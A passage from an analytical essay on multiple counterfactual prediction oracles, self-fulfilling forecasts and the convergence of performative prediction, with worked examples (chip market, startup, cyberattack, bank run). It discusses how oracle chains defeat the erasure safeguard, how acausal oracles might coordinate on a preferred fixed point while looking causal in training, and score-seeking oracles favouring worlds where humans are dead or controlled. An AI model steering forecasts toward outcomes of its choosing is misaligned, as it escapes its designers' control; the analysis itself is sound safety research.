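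The chip-market chain never reaches exactly 0.40, but if the oracles report whole percentages, a chain of eight gives 40% and adding more does not change the answer. A chain can also settle at its first step, as it does with the earlier formula for drift towards the forecast. The baseline b is a fixed point of that formula, so the answer is b for any number of oracles.

For small n, the non-existence design keeps some of the protection that erasure loses. Two erasure oracles whose forecasts are almost certain to reach the public answer about 0.40. Two non-existence oracles answer 0.60, halfway between the fixed point and the baseline the companies wanted to know. A mixed pair falls in between. Suppose OpenAI's oracle uses the non-existence design and DeepMind's uses erasure. OpenAI's oracle predicts a world in which DeepMind's oracle is alone and answers 0.80, so it forecasts f(0.80) = 0.60.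 DeepMind's oracle predicts a world in which people read that forecast, so it answers f(0.60) = 0.50.

All this assumes that nobody fills the gap left by the missing oracle. Let r again be the chance that people build a replacement and read its forecast in time. The imagined world then contains n oracles with probability r and n − 1 otherwise. For n of 2 or more, extending the leak-probability equation gives

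A(n) = (1 − r) f(A(n − 1)) + r f(A(n)).

With r = 0.5, the forecast in the chip market is 0.67 with one oracle, 0.49 with two and 0.43 with three, compared with 0.80, 0.60 and 0.50 without replacement. At r = 1, any fixed point is a solution, as it is for a single oracle that is certain to be replaced.

### The startup: the baseline decides

Heitzig calls the startup's response function g. Starting from the baseline of 0.4, g gives 0.31 and then 0.23, and the forecasts keep falling towards the fixed point at 0.1.

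Adding oracles makes the forecasts more accurate because it makes the startup more likely to fail in the way they predict. With one oracle, the founder's true chance of success is 0.31 and the forecast is nine points too high. With five, her true chance is 0.12 and the forecast is less than two points too high.

This chain cannot reach the optimistic fixed point at 0.9, however many oracles it has. Between 0.1 and 0.8, g(p) is below p, so each forecast is lower than the last. Because g is increasing, a forecast below 0.8 produces a probability below g(0.8) = 0.8, so forecasts cannot cross this unstable fixed point from below. Every baseline below 0.8 is in the basin of 0.1, meaning that repeatedly applying g leads to 0.1, and every baseline above 0.8 is in the basin of 0.9.

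Distance from the baseline doesn't matter. A baseline of 0.7 is much closer to 0.9 than to 0.1, but its chain still ends at 0.1. Heitzig considers and rejects a rule that would direct a forecaster to the nearest stable fixed point. Such a rule would switch between outcomes at the midpoint, 0.5, although nothing about the founder or her investors changes there. In his view it is right to leave out equilibria in other basins, because someone who starts from the baseline and keeps asking for an updated answer will not reach them. (His own proposal is to report a set of probabilities instead of one.)

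Near the barrier, a small difference in the baseline eventually has a large effect, but this can take many oracles. From a baseline of 0.79, a chain of ten oracles would forecast 0.75 and a chain of eighteen would forecast 0.50, with longer chains approaching 0.1. From 0.81, the forecasts would rise slowly towards 0.9. With two or three oracles, the founder would hardly notice which side of the barrier the baseline was on.

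### The cyberattack: one more oracle reverses the forecast

The fixed point here is 0.5, and the baseline of 0.6 is only 0.1 away. But each step multiplies the distance by −1.5, so the forecasts switch sides of 0.5 and move further from it each time: 0.60, 0.35, 0.725, 0.1625. The next step would give a number above 1, so the cut-off sets it to 0.95. After that, the forecasts alternate between 0.05 and 0.95.

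Suppose five governments each have an oracle. All five oracles forecast an attack with probability 0.95, so everyone installs protection and the true probability is 0.05. If a sixth government builds an oracle, all six forecast 0.05, so nobody takes precautions and the true probability is 0.95. The published forecasts are wrong by 90 percentage points in both cases, although every oracle has correctly answered the question its designers gave it.

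The values 0.05 and 0.95 form a two-cycle, and a pair of erasure oracles could give both at the same time. Under the non-existence design, identical oracles in the same world always agree, so both values appear only if the number of oracles changes. Comparing the oracles' forecasts would therefore not reveal a problem.

### Level-k reasoning

Game theorists use a similar chain, called level-k reasoning, to describe how people choose when they have to guess what others will do. *Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking* (Crawford, Costa-Gomes and Iriberri, 2012) surveys this theory. The chain starts at level 0, a naive guess about other people's behaviour. A level-1 player gives the best response to level 0, a level-2 player to level 1, and so on. If the absence of forecasts counts as level 0, a lone oracle is at level 1 and an oracle among n is at level n, which fits Hudson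 and Treutlein's count.

The resemblance extends to the algebra. Angeletos and Lian (2022), in *Dampening General Equilibrium*, apply level-k reasoning to an economy in which people's spending depends partly on how much they expect others to spend. If θ is the direct effect of some change on spending and α is the strength of the feedback from other people's spending, then spending at level k is

xₖ = θ + αxₖ₋₁.

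This is the chip-market recursion with θ as the constant and α as the slope. When α is between 0 and 1, people who reason to a finite level account for only part of the feedback, and spending approaches its equilibrium as the level of reasoning rises. When α is between −1 and 0, spending alternates between above and below the equilibrium from one level to the next.

Angeletos and Lian call this overshooting a bug in the theory. They prefer variants such as reflective equilibrium, in which people's conjecture moves continuously towards the outcome it would produce. In the cyberattack example, such a conjecture would fall from 0.60 to 0.50 and stay there. But for oracles of the non-existence design, the overshooting is a real prediction, because the number of oracles must be a whole number, whereas an economist can treat a person's depth of reasoning as continuous.

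The two theories also differ in why the chain is finite. A level-k player believes that others reason one step less than she does, and she may be wrong. Crawford and colleagues think people stop at low levels mainly because they don't expect others to go further, though they say the evidence isn't conclusive. The oracles' chain doesn't depend on a false belief. All n oracles are at the same level in the real world, and each can know this. They reason one step less in the imagined world because it contains one fewer oracle.

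### How much depends on the starting point

In level-k models, the analyst has to choose how level-0 players behave, and often has them pick at random among the available actions. *Level-k Thinking in the Extensive Form* (2023) describes any such choice as necessarily ad hoc, because it comes from outside the theory, but extremely useful, because it sharpens the predictions. Crawford and colleagues add that level-0 players need not exist and may be only a level-1 player's idea of other people. The baseline b has a similar position in the chain. When five oracles exist, none of them forecasts b, which enters only through predictions about worlds with fewer oracles. Unlike level-0 behavior, though, b is a fact about the world rather than the analyst's choice.

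Game theory also has a way to test how much the starting point matters. A choice is 1-rationalizable if it is a best response to something the other players might do, 2-rationalizable if it is a best response to 1-rationalizable choices, and so on. The assumption about level 0 determines which of the k-rationalizable choices is the level-k prediction. For the oracles, we can similarly let the baseline be anything from 0 to 1 and see which forecasts remain possible.

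In the chip market, the range narrows quickly as oracles are added. With two oracles, forecasts must lie between 0.20 and 0.70, with three between 0.30 and 0.55, and with four between 0.35 and 0.475. Someone who knows nothing about b can therefore say roughly what a large group of oracles will forecast. For the startup, the range is 0.05 to 0.95 with two oracles and never becomes narrower than 0.1 to 0.9. In the cyberattack example, it stays at 0.05 to 0.95 however many oracles there are. Crawford and colleagues report an extreme case of this failure to narrow in the coordination and outguessing games they study, where any strategy is a best response to some belief, so rationalizability excludes nothing.

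Angeletos and Lian leave aside feedback strengths outside the range from −1 to 1, where the influence of level 0 grows without limit as the level rises. The cut-offs in the cyberattack example limit this growth but don't remove the problem. A baseline of 0.501 is almost exactly at the fixed point, yet with seventeen oracles the forecast reaches 0.95, and an eighteenth changes it to 0.05. If the baseline were 0.49 instead of 0.60, the forecasts would eventually be low for odd numbers of oracles and high for even numbers.

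### What the oracles have to know

To calculate A(n), an oracle needs to know n, f and b, and that the other oracles have the same design and information. With three oracles, OpenAI's has to predict what DeepMind's would output in a world without OpenAI's. To do that, it has to know what DeepMind's would predict for the third oracle in a world without either. Each additional oracle adds another layer to what an oracle must know about the others' knowledge.

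The number of layers is finite, so the requirement is weaker than in a usual justification of equilibrium by reasoning alone. As Crawford and colleagues explain, that justification assumes common knowledge of rationality, with unlimited layers of "she knows that he knows". It also assumes that players know one another's beliefs. An oracle in the chain can start from b and calculate the forecasts one after another, without solving for a fixed point.

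Small differences in what the oracles know about each other can still change the result. Suppose that of two oracles in the chip market, OpenAI's estimates the baseline at 0.8 and DeepMind's estimates it at 0.6. If each assumes that the other shares its estimate, OpenAI's forecasts f(0.8) = 0.60 and DeepMind's forecasts f(0.6) = 0.50. If each knows the other's estimate but keeps its own, OpenAI's forecasts 0.50 and DeepMind's forecasts 0.60, because OpenAI's oracle expects DeepMind's to announce 0.6 when alone and predicts the effect of that announcement, and DeepMind's does the same with 0.8.

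The recursion also uses the same f at every step, as if five agreeing oracles had no more influence than one. This is doubtful, since agreement usually makes a forecast more persuasive. If fₘ describes the response to m agreeing forecasts, the recursion becomes

A(n) = fₙ₋₁(A(n − 1)).

The oracles would then need to know a different response function for each possible number of oracles. Even one response function is hard to learn, because people reveal their response only to forecasts they have read. When five oracles exist, people read A(5), but calculating it requires knowing how people would respond to b, A(2), A(3) and A(4), which nobody in that world publishes. Heitzig lists a related open question, which is how to estimate the response to reports that the oracle never makes. An error in the estimated baseline halves at every step in the chip market, but in the cyberattack example it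 grows by half at every step until the forecasts reach a cut-off.

Even n may not be well defined. Hudson and Treutlein point out that it is hard to say exactly what an oracle is. Many existing systems make predictions and sometimes fulfil them, and people can do the same without a machine, as in an asset bubble. They raise this as a problem for imagining a world without oracles, but it also makes oracles hard to count. Whether a bank's forecasting model is the sixth oracle or part of the background makes little difference in the chip market, but in the cyberattack example the same choice changes the forecast from 0.95 to 0.05.

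### When n is uncertain

Companies and governments may keep their oracles secret, so an oracle may not know how many others exist. At one extreme, it knows nothing about their number except that there is some chance, q, that it is the only one. Suppose the other oracles are equally ignorant. Removing one oracle from the world then doesn't change what the rest know, so they give the same forecast p as before. The imagined world has no forecast with probability q and the forecast p otherwise, which gives

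p = qb + (1 − q) f(p).

This is the leak-probability equation with r = 1 − q. There is no longer a finite chain, and the oracles again have to solve for an equilibrium. Angeletos and Lian describe a similar model, in which people believe that only a share λ of others have the same information as they do, while the rest don't react. Their behaviour also solves a fixed-point equation, with the feedback α reduced to αλ.

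In the cyberattack example, this uncertainty helps by removing the reversals, since no oracle can tell whether the number of oracles is odd or even. With q = 0.1, identical oracles forecast about 0.504, and the true probability after publication is about 0.494. An oracle with some idea of the number falls between knowing it exactly and not knowing it at all. Suppose it knows only that the imagined world contains fewer than n oracles, gives each possible number the same probability, and assumes that oracles in smaller worlds reason the same way with a smaller upper limit. The forecasts for n = 1, 2, 3 and 4 are then 0.60, 0.475, 0.496 and 0.498, settling near 0.5. This resembles the cognitive hierarchy model that Crawford and colleagues describe, in which each player responds to a mixture of all lower levels instead of only the one just below.

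For the startup, uncertainty about n can make things worse by adding solutions. With a known number of oracles and a baseline of 0.4, the forecast can only fall towards 0.1. If the oracles can't count one another and q = 0.1, the only solution is about 0.16. But if q is below roughly 0.01, there are also solutions near 0.8 and 0.9. At q = 0.005, every oracle could forecast about 0.89 because it expects the others to do the same.

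## How much search the chain performs and which fixed point it finds

Each step in these calculations corrects a forecast that people's reactions would have made wrong. Hudson and Treutlein argue that these corrections are dangerous because they put search power into finding self-fulfilling predictions, which the system's designers chose counterfactual oracles to avoid.

### The search-power argument

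In the chip market, OpenAI's oracle might start with a forecast of 0.80. DeepMind's would respond with 0.60, and OpenAI's would then move to 0.50. Each revision correctly answers the question the oracle's designers asked, and the oracles keep revising until their forecasts reach a fixed point or the computing power runs out.

This can happen even if no oracle gains anything from a self-fulfilling prediction. The improvements both companies want, such as a better model of the market or more computing power, take the process further. Erasing an occasional forecast at one company doesn't stop it, because people can still read the other company's forecasts. Hudson and Treutlein conclude that an erasure oracle inside such a system is indistinguishable from an oracle that isn't counterfactual.

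The same process occurs in machine learning when a developer repeatedly fits a new model to the data that the last one produced. Treutlein and Hudson show that for a forecaster with a strictly proper score, this retraining amounts to repeatedly replacing p with f(p). A developer has to publish each forecast and wait for the outcome, but the oracles can calculate the same steps before anyone publishes anything, so nobody outside sees the intermediate forecasts.

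The chain performs a search only in a weak sense, because at each step it considers one forecast and moves to the response, without comparing candidates or keeping the best. The number of steps depends on the design. Under the non-existence design, n oracles take n − 1 steps from the baseline, and extra computing power doesn't add any. Only computing power limits the number of steps under the erasure design. Adding a third or fourth oracle there doesn't add steps, because all the oracles can revise their forecasts in the same round.

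The erasure process also needs a loop. *The Reflexivity Threshold* (Mahrous and Di Pietro, 2026) describes systems of predictors by a matrix that records how strongly each predictor's model can change every other predictor's best response. If DeepMind published its forecasts and OpenAI always withheld its own, DeepMind's oracle would answer 0.80, because buyers would have nothing to read if DeepMind's forecast were missing. OpenAI's oracle would answer 0.60, and the process would end.

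### Counting the steps

For a straight-line response with slope s between 0 and 1, each step multiplies the distance to the fixed point by s. A forecast that starts a distance d away therefore comes within a tolerance e after k steps, where k is the smallest whole number above

ln(d/e) / ln(1/s).

The chip market forecast starts 0.4 from the fixed point and the slope is 0.5, so it takes 9 steps to come within 0.001. With a slope of 0.95, it would take 117 steps. The table uses a starting distance of 0.4 in every row. Its last column shows the gap between the baseline forecast and the true probability after people have read that forecast.

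| Slope of f | Steps to come within 0.001 of the fixed point | Error of the baseline forecast once people read it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 57 | 0.04 |
| 0.95 | 117 | 0.02 |
| 0.99 | 597 | 0.004 |

Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) note in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that the number of retraining steps grows roughly as 1/(1 − s) when the feedback s is close to 1. Raising s from 0.95 to 0.99 therefore multiplies the number of steps by about five.

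The search takes longest when the forecasts have the least error to correct. With a slope of 0.99, people go along with almost any forecast, so the baseline forecast misses the outcome by less than half a percentage point even though it is 40 points from the fixed point. Nearly every prediction in such a market is already self-fulfilling, and a long search isn't needed to produce one. The step count measures how far the oracles move from the baseline and is a poor guide to how much influence their forecasts have.

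A real chain may also have too few oracles to get close to the fixed point. Under the non-existence design, coming within 0.001 of it takes 10 oracles at a slope of 0.5 and 118 at a slope of 0.95. With five oracles at the steeper slope, the prediction would still be 0.33 away. A lone oracle that expects a successor doesn't have this limit on its number of steps, but any doubt about the successor makes it settle short of the fixed point. If the chance of a successor is 90% and the slope is 0.95, the equilibrium lies 0.28 from the fixed point, and the calculation comes within 0.001 of that equilibrium in about 31 steps.

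An oracle that knows f doesn't have to take these steps. If f is continuous and f(p) is greater than p, some fixed point lies above p, and if f(p) is smaller, one lies below. Each test of the remaining interval's midpoint halves the interval, so ten tests locate a fixed point to within 0.001, whatever the slope. For a single probability, this takes so little computation that limiting the oracle's computing power offers no real protection.

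### Finding a fixed point and choosing one

Hudson and Treutlein give an example in which a forecast of either 80% or 30% for an event would be accurate if made. An oracle that maximises its expected score would forecast 80%, because the outcome is then easier to predict. Under squared error, the expected loss is 0.16 at 80% and 0.21 at 30%. An oracle that only reports its honest estimate has no such reason to choose 80%, so something else must determine which forecast it gives.

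The baseline, which is the event's probability without any forecast, determines which fixed point the chain reaches. Suppose that f is increasing, that an unstable fixed point at 0.5 separates the two forecasts, 0.3 and 0.8, and that the baseline is 0.4. The chain then leads to 0.3, even though 0.8 would earn a higher score. In the startup example, the stable fixed points at 0.1 and 0.9 are equally predictable, so neither would earn a higher score. The chain goes to 0.1 because the founder's prospects were poor without a forecast.

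Treutlein and Hudson think an oracle that finds a fixed point without choosing among the possible ones is safer than one that maximises its score. They mean a single oracle that takes its beliefs about the world as given when it picks a forecast. Such an oracle reports what it believes, which gives people better information for their decisions. It also lets designers try to ensure that the only fixed point is a safe one. And because the oracle doesn't optimise which fixed point it finds, it cannot select one to pursue a goal that conflicts with human interests.

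The argument about goals applies to the chain, but the argument about information applies only partly. When five governments' oracles forecast a cyberattack with probability 0.95 and the true probability is 0.05, none of those forecasts is an oracle's estimate of what will happen after publication.

When an oracle doesn't choose among fixed points, the one it reaches depends on the starting point and the details of the procedure, as Treutlein and Hudson say. The bank-run response, for example, has fixed points at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. If the baseline chance of a run were 0.7, the chain would climb towards 0.9. Repeatedly halving the interval from 0 to 1 would instead lead to 0.1, because a forecast of 0.5, the first one tested, produces a chance of a run below 0.5. Both procedures search only for a self-consistent forecast, regardless of whether the bank survives.

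When OpenAI's oracle takes DeepMind's forecast as given, it has one best answer, so it can't move the pair from one fixed point to another. But Hudson and Treutlein also consider "acausal" oracles, which treat their own choice as evidence about what similar oracles will do. Two identical acausal oracles could each reason that the other will select the same forecast, and both could select the more predictable fixed point. Hudson and Treutlein hope that training will produce oracles that ignore such connections. They warn, however, that a capable acausal oracle would behave like a causal one on the training examples, so good results there wouldn't show which kind training had produced.

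More search could have a similar effect in a single oracle that considers each prediction in isolation but accounts for that prediction's influence. Hudson and Treutlein expect such an oracle to give the first fixed point it finds or, if it knows of several, the one with the highest expected accuracy. If they are right, a search thorough enough to find several fixed points would let the oracle choose among them, though they describe this selection as poorly understood.

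### Harm from a fixed point that nobody chose

Treutlein and Hudson accept that merely finding a fixed point can have bad consequences. They think the safest oracles would predict only things they cannot influence. An oracle that finds fixed points without choosing among them could be acceptable if there is only one and it is safe, or if a fixed point picked at random is likely to be safe. The bank with a baseline of 0.7 fails the first condition and may well fail the second.

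Perdomo constructs a case in which self-consistency leads to the least informative forecast possible. The response is

f(p) = p + 0.01 for p up to 0.5, and f(p) = p − 0.01 above that.

A forecast of 0 has an expected squared error of only 0.01 here, because the event then happens one time in a hundred. A forecast of 1 does equally well. A forecaster who randomizes equally between 0.5 and a number just above it can satisfy continuous calibration tests as closely as he likes. But the event then happens half the time, and his expected squared error is about 0.25, the highest any forecaster can get against this response.

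The chain leads to the same place. Suppose the baseline is 0.03. A chain of one oracle forecasts 0.03, a chain of two forecasts 0.04, and each additional oracle adds 0.01 until a chain of 48 forecasts 0.50. After that, the forecast alternates between 0.51 and 0.50. At every length, the published forecast is only one percentage point off the true probability, but the repeated corrections raise that probability from about 0.03 to about 0.50.

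In the worst scenario for oracles that pursue a high score, they favour the most predictable worlds, which Hudson and Treutlein fear may be ones in which all humans are dead or controlled by a hostile superintelligence. The chain has no general tendency towards predictable worlds, as Perdomo's response shows, but it also has no tendency to avoid bad ones.

### Whether fixed points must look acceptable

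Hudson and Treutlein conjecture that fixed points are likely to look good to the people who receive them. An oracle affects the world through people's reactions to its answers, so a prediction comes true only if the people who read it act as it assumes. If an oracle predicts that a minister will sign a treaty and that the treaty will ruin her country, she won't sign, and the prediction will be wrong.

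A system that optimises for how good an outcome looks usually sacrifices how good it actually is. Hudson and Treutlein reply that this pressure is weaker here, because a prediction only has to look good enough for people to go along with it. If people can go along with it only up to some limit, making the prediction look better beyond that point gains the oracle nothing.

They also name two exceptions. Readers may not see that their own action causes the bad outcome, or the action may be sensible for each person even though the joint result is bad, as when investors sell because they have read that the market will fall. A bank run is another example of the second exception. A depositor who reads that a run is 90% likely is right to withdraw her money, and when enough depositors do so, the bank fails.

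The people who act on a forecast may also not be the ones harmed by the outcome. An investor who reads a gloomy forecast and drops the startup may lose little, while the founder loses her company. The conjecture also covers only fixed points, and a finite chain may not reach one. In the cyberattack example, the reassuring forecast of 0.05 from six oracles makes the attack likely. The conjecture is most convincing when the same person reads the forecast, can prevent the outcome and would be harmed by it.

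### Predictors and users who settle together

A predictor and its users can also arrive at self-fulfilling forecasts without searching for them. Suppose a restaurant owner asks a model each week how many portions of each dish she will sell, and cooks that many. A dish with a low forecast sells out early, so her records show low sales, and regular customers learn to order something else. The model trains on those records, so forecasts that work well as instructions persist, and her sales become more regular each week. Together they optimise for forecasts that are easy to fulfil, even though she only wants to avoid waste and the model only fits past sales.

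If the model learns how the owner adapts, it can immediately predict the pattern she would otherwise have reached months later. Part of the convergence then happens in the computation instead of in the kitchen. This gives a weaker guarantee of reaching a fixed point than a formal search would, but unlike the chain, it favours predictions that people can readily carry out. When the same people consult the same predictor repeatedly, finding a fixed point is therefore harder to distinguish from choosing one.

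### Many quantities at once

Halving an interval works for a single probability. It doesn't extend directly to fifty related forecasts, such as the chances of a price rise for fifty kinds of chip, because the error in one forecast no longer shows which way to move the whole set.

Anagnostides and colleagues study how hard the general problem is, measuring the strength of the feedback by a number ρ. For forecasts scored by squared error, ρ bounds how much the response can magnify the distance between two sets of forecasts, so it takes the place of the slope s. If ρ is below 1, there is only one fixed point, and each step multiplies the distance to it by at most ρ, however many quantities there are. The step counts above therefore still apply.

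When ρ is just above 1, finding a performatively stable point becomes PPAD-hard. PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution, though finding it may mean following an extremely long path. Finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game is one of the hardest problems in the class, and nobody knows an efficient method for it. The required precision determines how far above 1 the difficulty starts. At a tolerance of 0.001 in the paper's measure of stability, the hard cases include some with ρ at about 1.07.

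These cases can be hard even when the response is linear, because forecasts of probabilities must stay between 0 and 1. One has to work out which forecasts end up at 0, which at 1 and which in between, and for fifty forecasts there are about 7 × 10²³ combinations. The hardness result makes it unlikely that any shortcut works in every case.

Part of the proof shows where the difficulty comes from. Take any fixed-point problem, which asks for an x with T(x) = x, and suppose people respond to a forecast x with

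g(x) = (1 − λ)x + λT(x),

where λ is small. People mostly go along with whatever they read and move only slightly towards T(x). The fixed points of g are exactly those of T, so finding one is as hard as the original problem, although ρ is close to 1. But g(x) differs from x by only λ times the distance between T(x) and x. A user who tolerates errors of that size has nothing to search for, just as in the market with a slope of 0.99.

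Anagnostides and colleagues also prove a limit that doesn't depend on unproven assumptions about PPAD. If a method learns about the response only by trying forecasts and observing the results, the number of tries it needs in the worst case grows exponentially with the number of quantities. The oracles' step-by-step corrections are such a method, with one try per step.

These results weaken the search-power argument for systems with strong feedback and many quantities, because there the oracles may well run out of computing power before they find a fixed point. But they are worst-case results, and don't show that any particular market is a hard case. They also don't restore the protection that erasure was supposed to give, because an unfinished search still ends with a forecast that people read, and that forecast can be far from the baseline.

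### What randomising makes easier

The hardness applies to finding a single stable model. Farina and Perdomo showed that a random mixture of models avoids it, and that a developer can get such a mixture by running an ordinary training method, such as gradient descent, and drawing at random from the models produced along the way. This takes many deployments, each of which means putting a model into use and observing how people respond. For a convex loss (one whose graph curves upwards or is straight), the error bound is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of deployments. Leaving constants aside, an error of 0.001 takes about a million deployments.

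*Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) reduces this to roughly d log(1/ε) deployments, where d is the number of model parameters and ε is the permitted error. With fifty parameters and an error of 0.001, that is about 350, again ignoring constants and smaller factors. The method repeatedly cuts away part of the space of possible models, much as bisection shrinks an interval. Farina and Perdomo prove that no method can do much better in the worst case when ε is below 1/d. If ρ is at most 1 and the loss is suitably curved, averaging the models in the mixture gives a single stable model.

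Perdomo's randomised, calibrated forecasts are also easy to learn without knowing f, provided that they affect only outcomes and not the data they are based on. Halving the error takes about four times as many observations. But as the coin-toss example shows, such calibration can be of very little use.

These methods don't directly help a chain of non-existence oracles, because the chain produces one definite forecast and has no mixture to draw from. The methods matter more for companies that keep retraining their oracles on outcomes that published forecasts have influenced. Such companies can reach a self-consistent mixture through training alone, even if no oracle reasons about another.

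### Long texts

Oracles can also predict texts, such as the report that an industry association will publish next year. A self-fulfilling text is one that the association would write after reading it as a prediction. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are more than 10²³⁰⁰ possible texts of 500 words, and they have no natural order that would allow a search by repeated halving. If the response is continuous, Brouwer's theorem guarantees a self-consistent set of probabilities over all the texts, but it doesn't guarantee that any single text is a fixed point.

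The chain settles quickly, however long the text is, if readers respond so weakly to the prediction that differences between predictions shrink at each step. If readers respond strongly, the exponential limit suggests that no general method will reliably find a self-fulfilling text. The oracles' output then depends on the starting text and on when they stop.

Randomising helps less here. For a language model with a billion parameters, d log(1/ε) is about seven billion deployments at an error of 0.001. The older method's bound doesn't grow with d in the same way, but it still requires a million deployments, far too many for an annual report. Both guarantees also assume a convex loss, which large neural networks generally don't have.

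However, a text can be self-fulfilling in the parts that matter without matching word for word. If chip buyers look only at how large a shortage, if any, the report predicts, the oracles need a self-consistent answer only to that question. They can find it in about ten tests and write the other 500 words around it.

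## When mutual prediction converges and when it fails

When oracles keep revising their forecasts in response to one another, the forecasts approach the fixed point in the chip market example and move away from it in the cyberattack example, even though a fixed point exists in both. Whether the forecasts reach it depends on how steeply people's response rises or falls near the fixed point and, with several predictors, on which of them influence which.

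### The slope test

With a straight-line response, each revision from p to f(p) multiplies the distance to the fixed point by the slope. This is also approximately true of a curved f near a fixed point p*, where its graph is nearly a straight line. If the slope of f at p* is between −1 and 1, the distance shrinks with every revision, and if it is above 1 or below −1, the distance grows. A positive slope keeps the forecasts on one side of the fixed point, while a negative slope makes them alternate between too high and too low. If the slope is exactly 1 or −1, it doesn't determine by itself whether the forecasts converge. With f(p) = 1 − p, for example, forecasts that start at 0.2 alternate between 0.2 and 0.8 forever.

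For the startup, the slope is about 0.49 at the fixed point 0.1, 1.17 at 0.8 and 0.79 at 0.9, so forecasts can settle at 0.1 or 0.9 but move away from 0.8. The test is local. It guarantees that forecasts close enough to 0.9 will converge to it, but it doesn't show how close they have to be. Treutlein and Hudson also give a global condition. If f has a Lipschitz constant below 1, repeated revision leads to the same fixed point from any starting forecast. The startup can't meet this condition because it has three fixed points.

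In the election with complacent voters, the slope at the fixed point is about −0.56 when the candidate's baseline chance is 0.8, so the forecasts settle. A stronger candidate has more supporters who might stay at home, which makes the slope steeper. Once the baseline exceeds about 0.93, the slope is below −1 and the forecasts no longer settle. If the candidate would be certain to win without a forecast, the forecasts end up alternating between 1 and 0.5, because announcing a forecast of 1 lowers the chance of winning to 0.5, and announcing 0.5 raises it back to 1.

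### Several predictors at once

*Multiplayer Performative Prediction* (Narang, Faulkner and colleagues, 2022) extends the test to predictors that share an environment. In one example, several navigation apps forecast travel times, and drivers' responses to all the apps together determine how long each journey takes. In each round of retraining, every app fits the best model to the latest data. The apps then release their new models at the same time, which changes the data for the next round.

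Three numbers enter their test. For predictor i, γᵢ bounds how far its data shift when the whole set of models changes by one unit, and βᵢ bounds how strongly the gradient of its loss reacts to a shift in the data. The number α is a minimum curvature, which measures how sharply the losses rise away from the best models. A sharply curved loss holds the best model in place. The ratio βᵢγᵢ/α therefore limits how far predictor i's best model can move, and the test combines these ratios into

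ρ = √[(β₁γ₁/α)² + … + (βₙγₙ/α)²].

If ρ is below 1, there is exactly one performatively stable equilibrium, and each round multiplies the distance to it by at most ρ.

The proof compares two possible sets of models, a distance d apart. Retraining from each produces two new sets. If these were far apart, the curvature of the losses would require a large difference between the gradients. But the gradients differ only because the data differ, and the data differ at most in proportion to d. The new sets are therefore no more than ρd apart. If ρ is below 1, Banach's fixed point theorem guarantees that retraining has exactly one fixed point and that repeated retraining converges to it from any starting set.

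The theorem assumes curved losses, data that respond smoothly, and retraining that always finds the exact optimum. Narang and colleagues acknowledge that the last assumption is largely conceptual. When each predictor takes one gradient step per round, with the step size they choose, their proof requires ρ to be below about 0.29. With random samples and smaller steps, they show that the predictors again approach the equilibrium for any ρ below 1, though some noise remains.

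Farina and Perdomo point out that the condition on ρ becomes harder to meet as predictors are added. Four predictors with ratios of 0.4 give ρ = 0.8, but ten give ρ = 1.26. The formula adds up the influences without accounting for which predictors affect which.

### Keeping track of who moves whom

Mahrous and Di Pietro (preprint, October 2026) record this information in a matrix with entries Γᵢⱼ = aᵢⱼ/μᵢ. Here aᵢⱼ bounds how strongly a change in predictor j's model can affect the gradient of predictor i's loss, and μᵢ is the curvature of that loss. If forecasts are scored by squared error, a one-point change in j's forecast can move i's best forecast by up to Γᵢⱼ points.

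For two erasure oracles, the diagonal entries Γ₁₁ and Γ₂₂ are zero, because neither oracle takes its own influence into account. If the response has slope s and the leak probability is r, the other two entries are r|s|.

Suppose every forecast starts slightly wrong and, in each round, the errors spread with the strengths in the matrix. The errors may grow or shrink unevenly at first, but over many rounds the largest ones change by a typical factor per round, called the spectral radius of the matrix. If two predictors move each other with strengths a and b, an error returns after two rounds multiplied by ab, so the spectral radius is √(ab).

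Mahrous and Di Pietro prove that if the spectral radius is below 1, there is a single performatively stable equilibrium and retraining approaches it geometrically from any starting point. With some additional smoothness, the total loss from not yet being at the best response stays bounded however long retraining runs.

Their proof again follows two possible histories of the same system. If dⱼ is the distance between predictor j's models in the two histories, then after one round

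new dᵢ ≤ Γᵢ₁d₁ + Γᵢ₂d₂ + … + Γᵢₙdₙ.

When the spectral radius of Γ is below 1, repeated multiplication by Γ shrinks these distances toward zero. But Banach's theorem requires a single measure of distance that shrinks in every round. The Perron–Frobenius theorem, a result about non-negative matrices, gives each predictor a positive weight such that the largest weighted distance shrinks every round.

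The theorem assumes curved losses, bounded gradient sensitivity and models that can take any real values. Probabilities are limited to the range from 0 to 1, but the argument still works for oracles because their best responses never leave that range. Oracles that make small mistakes still end up near the equilibrium. For example, if two oracles move each other with strength 0.8 and each misses its best response by up to one percentage point per round, they end up within five percentage points of the equilibrium.

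For squared-error forecasts with linear responses, both tests can use the same matrix. The older test uses the square root of the sum of the matrix's squared entries, which is never smaller than the spectral radius.

| Predictors and strength of influence | Older test | Spectral radius |
|---|---|---|
| Two that move each other with strength 0.8 | 1.13 | 0.80 |
| Two that move each other with strengths 2 and 0.3 | 2.02 | 0.77 |
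| Ten in a ring, each moving the next with strength 0.9 | 2.85 | 0.90 |
| Two that move each other with strength 1.2 | 1.70 | 1.20 |
| One that moves another with strength 5, with no influence back | 5.00 | 0 |

The first row is the simplest example of how the two tests differ. If both forecasts are ten points too high, they can be at most eight points wrong after one round and 6.4 after two, so they must converge. The older test gives 1.13, which does not establish convergence, because it adds the two influences together even though each acts on a different predictor.

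The newer test can also be too cautious, because Γ contains only the sizes of the influences, not their signs. Suppose companies A and B retrain on outcomes that their published forecasts have affected. A one-point rise in either company's forecast raises its own next forecast by 0.6 points. A one-point rise in B's forecast also raises A's next forecast by 0.6 points, but a one-point rise in A's lowers B's by 0.6. The spectral radius of Γ is 1.2, so the test does not guarantee convergence. But the influences partly cancel, and the combined error (the square root of the sum of the two squared errors) shrinks by about 15 per cent per round.

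The matrix is harder to measure than to analyse, because each entry describes how one predictor would respond if another had published something different. Mahrous and Di Pietro note that a common shock can affect both predictors, so their forecasts can move together even when neither influences the other.

### Only loops can fail to settle

If influence runs only one way, the spectral radius is 0, however strong the influence is. Suppose a commercial bank's forecast moves five points for every point in the central bank's forecast, and a broker's moves five points for every point in the commercial bank's. Neither the central bank nor its data respond to the other two. Once the central bank has published, the commercial bank responds in the next round and the broker in the one after, and then the forecasts stop changing. A hierarchy with n levels settles within n rounds.

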